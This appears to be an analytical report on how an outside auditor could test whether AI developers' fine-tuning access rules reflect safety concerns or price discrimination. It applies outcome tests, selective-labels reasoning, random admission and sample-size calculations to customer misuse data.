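The test cannot distinguish safety gating from price discrimination where no new customers are admitted. According to *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, only existing active customers can keep training models, so a safe startup and a rich bank seeking access now would both be refused.

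### Dangerous products and valuable products

A developer's most dangerous model is usually also its most valuable, so strict access rules for its newest model could reflect either safety concerns or price discrimination. A useful comparison needs products that are dangerous but have little commercial value, or the reverse.

Microsoft's rules for Copilot Tuning are weak evidence of safety gating. In early 2026 Microsoft required 5,000 licences to tune an assistant for office documents, while an ordinary Azure customer could fine-tune GPT-4o, which probably carried more risk. OpenAI's 2025 rules are better evidence, because they required proof of identity for training a reasoning model but not for training its cheapest model. Anthropic's Mythos and Fable are better evidence still, because they are the same model at the same price with different safeguards.

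The weakness of this test is that developers usually assess the danger themselves. A developer that wanted to sell a profitable model widely could persuade itself that the model was safe, and its access rules would then match its assessment. The test would be much more convincing if it used an outside assessment completed before the developer set the rules.

### The timing of changes

If a developer opens fine-tuning to everyone ten days after a rival launches a new model, the timing alone is almost no evidence that the developer was responding to the rival, because launches are frequent. If some rival launched a notable model every 30 days, a change on a random date would have a 47% chance of falling within the 14 days after a launch. A critic would need a series of changes that each closely followed a launch.

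A rival's launch can also give a developer a legitimate safety reason to loosen a rule, as when the rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model. A launch would be more informative if the rival sold an equally capable model with strong safeguards, because attackers would gain little but the first developer would face more competition. If that developer then loosened its rules without new test results, the commercial explanation would look more plausible.

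Making access harder for the customers who spend the most can also be evidence of a safety motive, since a company interested only in revenue would usually avoid it. OpenAI did this when it stopped exempting its highest tiers from verification. It might still have had a commercial reason, because verification also helps keep out rivals who want to copy its models.

### The same model from another seller

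A model is equally dangerous whichever company bills the customer for it. AI/ML API resells access to AI models. Its help page *Do I need to be a Level 3 API user in OpenAI*, which answers a question about OpenAI's o3-mini, says that customers can use any model regardless of their API level, except for some that require a paid subscription to AI/ML API.

If that was true, OpenAI's tier did little to keep anyone away from the model. The tier would make more sense as a way to limit load on its computers or the risk of unpaid bills. But this is a vendor's sales claim about ordinary use, not fine-tuning, and OpenAI may never have agreed to it.

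Different rules at different sellers can be consistent with a safety motive if each seller makes an equivalent check. A cloud company that has already verified a customer's registration papers has less need to ask for them again. Identical rules don't prove a safety motive. A developer that charges customers different prices has to stop them from going to the most lenient seller, so it may also want the same gate everywhere.

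### Monitoring and suspending large customers

Microsoft's modified monitoring stops staff from reviewing approved customers' prompts. This would be evidence against the safety explanation if nothing replaced the lost review. The usual defence is that customers need confidentiality. An auditor could test that defence by asking what the customer does instead, such as keeping its own logs for an outside inspector, and whether a small law firm with equally sensitive data can get the same terms.

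Suspensions are harder to interpret because there are few large customers. Suppose a developer has 200 of them, and 1 in 1,000 customers deserves suspension each year, with the same rate for large and small customers. The chance that no large customer deserves suspension is 82% in a given year and 37% over five years. A developer that has never suspended a large customer may therefore have had no reason to.

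Developers may also have good reason to respond differently to large and small customers. When one person misuses a model at a company with 50,000 employees, the developer can remove that person, whereas a three-person startup might lose its whole account. It would be fairer to compare how long misuse continues for each group after the developer confirms it. The auditor would also need the reason for each suspension, since a developer might cut off a large customer because the customer had become a competitor.

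### Becker's outcome test

An auditor with data on many customers could use a more systematic method, which the economist Gary Becker proposed in 1957 for studying discrimination. Becker (1993), in *Nobel Lecture*, criticised studies that compare how often banks approve mortgages for black and white applicants with similar incomes and credit histories. He thought researchers should compare how profitable the loans turned out to be. A bank that discriminates will accept some barely profitable white applicants whom it would have turned down if they were black, so its loans to black customers should earn more on average.

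The idea is that prejudice costs the bank something, and the cost shows up in its results. A developer that favours large customers would similarly pay for it in extra misuse. Suppose its reviewers estimate each applicant's risk R and admit the applicant if

R ≤ t

where t is the highest risk they will accept. If the developer cares only about risk, t is the same for everyone. If it accepts startups up to a risk of 2 in 10,000 but large customers up to 6 in 10,000, the large customers who only just got in will misuse the service about three times as often as the startups who only just got in. Equal misuse rates among such borderline customers, whatever they spend, are what a rule based on risk alone should produce. This assumes that misuse by either group would do equal harm. Otherwise the auditor has to weight the rates by the size of the harm.

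The test works for decisions that involve a score or a reviewer's judgement, such as approving applications. It doesn't work directly on a usage tier, because everyone who barely qualifies has spent about the same amount.

Failing the test doesn't prove a commercial motive. In *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2022) show that bias can be indistinguishable from mistaken predictions, a badly measured outcome or some other aim. For example, a developer might knowingly accept more risk from a vaccine company because its work could save lives. They find that the test is valid if the decision-maker acts as though each group had a single cutoff. If other considerations the researcher can't see also affect decisions, the result may be wrong even when those considerations are unrelated to group membership.

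Mistaken predictions are quite plausible here. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, by the economist Peter Hull, shows that such tests can reveal that a decision-maker isn't ranking people by an accurate prediction. The Becker Friedman Institute adds in its summary of his work that a judge who fails may hold biased beliefs or make systematic mistakes without disliking the defendants. An account manager could also honestly overrate customers she knows.

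A developer could also pass the test while treating some startups unfairly. It might refuse a careful startup because it correctly believes that startups misuse fine-tuning more often on average. Economists call this statistical discrimination. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) found both statistical discrimination and racial bias in New York City bail decisions, and concluded that outcome tests leave out an important source of discrimination.

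### Refused applicants have no outcomes

An auditor can see what admitted customers did with fine-tuning, but not what refused applicants would have done. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which the data for judging a system come from that system's own decisions (described in D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*).

Looking only at admitted customers can mislead. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a decision-maker could minimise the disparity among the people it accepts and so hide the true disparity. It suggests using predictions in place of the missing outcomes for the people rejected. For fine-tuning, those predictions would probably come from data on admitted customers, who may be quite unlike the refused ones.

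A developer could get better evidence by admitting some borderline applicants at random. Comparing applicants just above and just below a cutoff shows only what happens at the cutoff, while random admission within a band around it covers a wider range. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) studies this approach, with customer loyalty programmes as one of its motivating problems.

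For example, a developer that requires $1,000 of past spending could instead admit everyone who has spent more than $1,500, nobody who has spent less than $500, and a random half of those in between. Random selection stops staff from picking the applicants they already like. If customers who have spent $600 misuse fine-tuning no more than those who have spent $1,400, the threshold isn't screening out risk within that range, though the developer still wouldn't know whether applicants who have spent only $20 are riskier.

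Widening the band gives more information, but the developer must turn away more customers it would normally admit. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) finds that other patterns of random admission work much better than a coin toss in the middle when the variable is skewed or when the developer has to admit more or fewer than half the applicants. Customer spending is probably very skewed, with many small accounts and a few huge ones.

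Letting in risky customers by lottery could be dangerous. A developer could limit the danger by including only applicants who had passed an identity check and by testing every finished model as usual. The developer shouldn't run the lottery at all for a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

### Averages can hide favouritism

Becker's argument concerns borderline customers, but auditors would often have only the average misuse rate for each group. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example in which white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. If the police search anyone with at least a 10% chance, they find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers. The lower rate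 makes it look as if the police need less suspicion to search a black driver, although they apply the same 10% threshold to everyone.

Comparing the average risk of admitted customers could hide favouritism towards large ones. Suppose a developer admits startups only up to a risk of 5 in 10,000, and every startup it admits has a risk of 4 in 10,000. It admits large customers up to a risk of 20 in 10,000. Nine in ten of those it admits have a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of 20, so their average is 2.9. The large customers then have a lower average risk than the startups, even though the developer's limit for them is four times as high.

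Simoiu and colleagues tried to solve the problem by estimating the limits and the spread of risk together, using 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina. Their method relied on differences between departments. A single developer may have only one review team, which would give an auditor much less variation to use.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose a test that uses both decision rates and outcomes. Applied to fine-tuning, one would infer that a developer held startups to a stricter standard only if it admitted them less often than other customers and the startups it admitted also misused the service less. They prove that this inference is correct if the chance that a customer is a startup steadily rises or steadily falls with estimated risk. They expect this condition to hold roughly when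 the decision-maker can judge both groups about equally well, and found that it did in data from lending, education and criminal justice.

Developers may not meet that condition, because they know far more about managed customers than about startups. In one of Gaebler and Goel's invented examples, a bank applies the same standard to two groups but can judge one more accurately. It lends to 38% of that group, and 67% of those borrowers repay, compared with 50% and 62% for the other group. The test wrongly indicates discrimination against the group the bank knows better.

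A developer's lack of knowledge about an applicant may itself be suspicious. Gaebler and Goel mention redlining, in which American lenders ignored good evidence of people's creditworthiness to justify denying loans to racial minorities. A developer would be doing something similar if it ignored a startup's safety certificate and client references, then refused the startup as an unknown risk.

Redlining also shows why an auditor must be careful about which differences to adjust for. Lenders excluded people by neighbourhood, and *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) points out that a study that controlled for neighbourhood would therefore find no racial discrimination. Similarly, if an auditor adjusted for managed status when comparing large and small customers, the small customers' disadvantage could disappear from the results.

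### Lighter monitoring hides misuse

Recorded misuse depends on how closely the developer monitors customers. Suppose large and small customers both misuse fine-tuning at a rate of 2 in 10,000, but the developer detects 80% of the misuse by small customers and 40% of the misuse by large ones. It will record 1.6 cases per 10,000 small customers and 0.8 per 10,000 large ones, so large customers will look twice as safe even though both groups misuse fine-tuning at the same rate.

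Tax authorities deal with this by checking some people at random. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) reports that the US Internal Revenue Service runs most audits to collect unpaid tax, but also audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate how common non-compliance is. Critics object that the random audits burden honest taxpayers.

A developer could do the same without reading anyone's confidential prompts. It could pick fine-tuned models at random from each customer group and test them with the same dangerous requests. This would show which of those models had lost their safeguards, but not whether the customers had meant to weaken them or had used the models to cause harm.

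### How many customers the test needs

Even with perfect monitoring, serious misuse may be too rare to compare. A standard formula gives the number of customers needed in each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two misuse rates. z₁ depends on how often the auditor is willing to report a difference that doesn't exist, and z₂ on how often the auditor wants to detect a real one. *Statistical primer*, an introductory article on sample sizes, lists z₁ as 1.960 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and z₂ as 0.842 for an 80% chance of detection.

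Suppose that 1 in 10,000 large customers and 2 in 10,000 small ones misuse fine-tuning. Then:

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.00009999 + 0.00019996) / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

So the auditor needs about 235,000 customers in each group. If the developer catches only half the misuse, the recorded rates fall by half and the required number per group doubles to about 471,000.

In April 2024, OpenAI said thousands of organisations were using its fine-tuning service. With 5,000 customers in each group, the auditor should expect to find an average of 0.5 misusers among the large customers and 1 among the small, with a 22% chance of finding none in either group. The misuse rate among small customers would have to be nearly 20 times the rate among large ones for the auditor to have a good chance of noticing the difference. A comparison of borderline customers would have an even smaller sample.

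Those organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models, but that count overstates how much evidence they provide. A customer who wants to misuse one model may well misuse the next, so a hundred models from one customer provide much less information than one model from each of a hundred customers.

### More common signs of trouble

The auditor would have to compare more frequent events, such as rejected training files or confirmed violations of the developer's policies. If 1% of one group and 2% of the other had their first file rejected, about 2,300 customers in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

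Rejected files are an imperfect measure of misuse. The clumsiest attackers are the most likely to have a file rejected, while those who encode their text may get through. A hospital or a security company may have many files that look dangerous but aren't. Large customers also upload more files. If the system wrongly rejected 1% of harmless files, a customer who uploaded 100 such files would have a 63% chance of at least one rejection. The auditor should therefore compare customers' first files or their rejection rates per file.

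Confirmed violations involve human judgement, so they are less likely to be classifier mistakes. But staff can confirm only the violations they review, so lighter monitoring of large customers would again bias the count. Many violations are also minor. To test whether either measure is useful, an auditor could pool the few serious cases from several developers over several years and check whether the customers involved had more rejected files or more prior violations than other customers.

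### Records for an outside auditor

| Record | What the auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every version of the access rules, with dates and internal reasons | Whether changes followed safety evidence or a rival's launch |
| Every application, including abandoned ones, with the decision and the reason | Whom the rules exclude |
| What the reviewer knew at the time, and any risk score | Which customers only just got in, and which evidence the reviewer ignored |
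| Each customer's spending, contract type and account team on the date of the decision | Whether commercial status affected the decision |
| Exceptions, appeals and messages from sales staff | Whether money replaced a failed check |
| Rejected files, failed safety tests, violations and suspensions, with dates and severity | Misuse rates, and how quickly the developer acted |
| The monitoring that applied to each customer, and the results of random checks | How much misuse the developer probably missed |
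| Prices after discounts, and the cost of vetting and support | Whether price differences match cost differences |
| Computing capacity when the developer limited access | Whether a shortage explains the limit |
| The rules that resellers and cloud companies applied | Whether customers could avoid the gate |

Developers publish a little of this evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft publish their current eligibility rules, though Microsoft doesn't explain how it chooses managed customers. Anthropic also publishes its grounds for refusing security applicants, how many accounts it bans and how many bans it reverses on appeal, but it doesn't break those numbers down by customer spending. OpenAI won't give rejected applicants further details about a verification decision.

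The easiest addition would be the number of applications and approvals in each spending band. These figures would give attackers almost no help. With about 385 applicants in each group, an auditor could tell a 50% approval rate from a 60% one. That would be enough to measure how far the rules exclude small customers, even if the reason remained in dispute.
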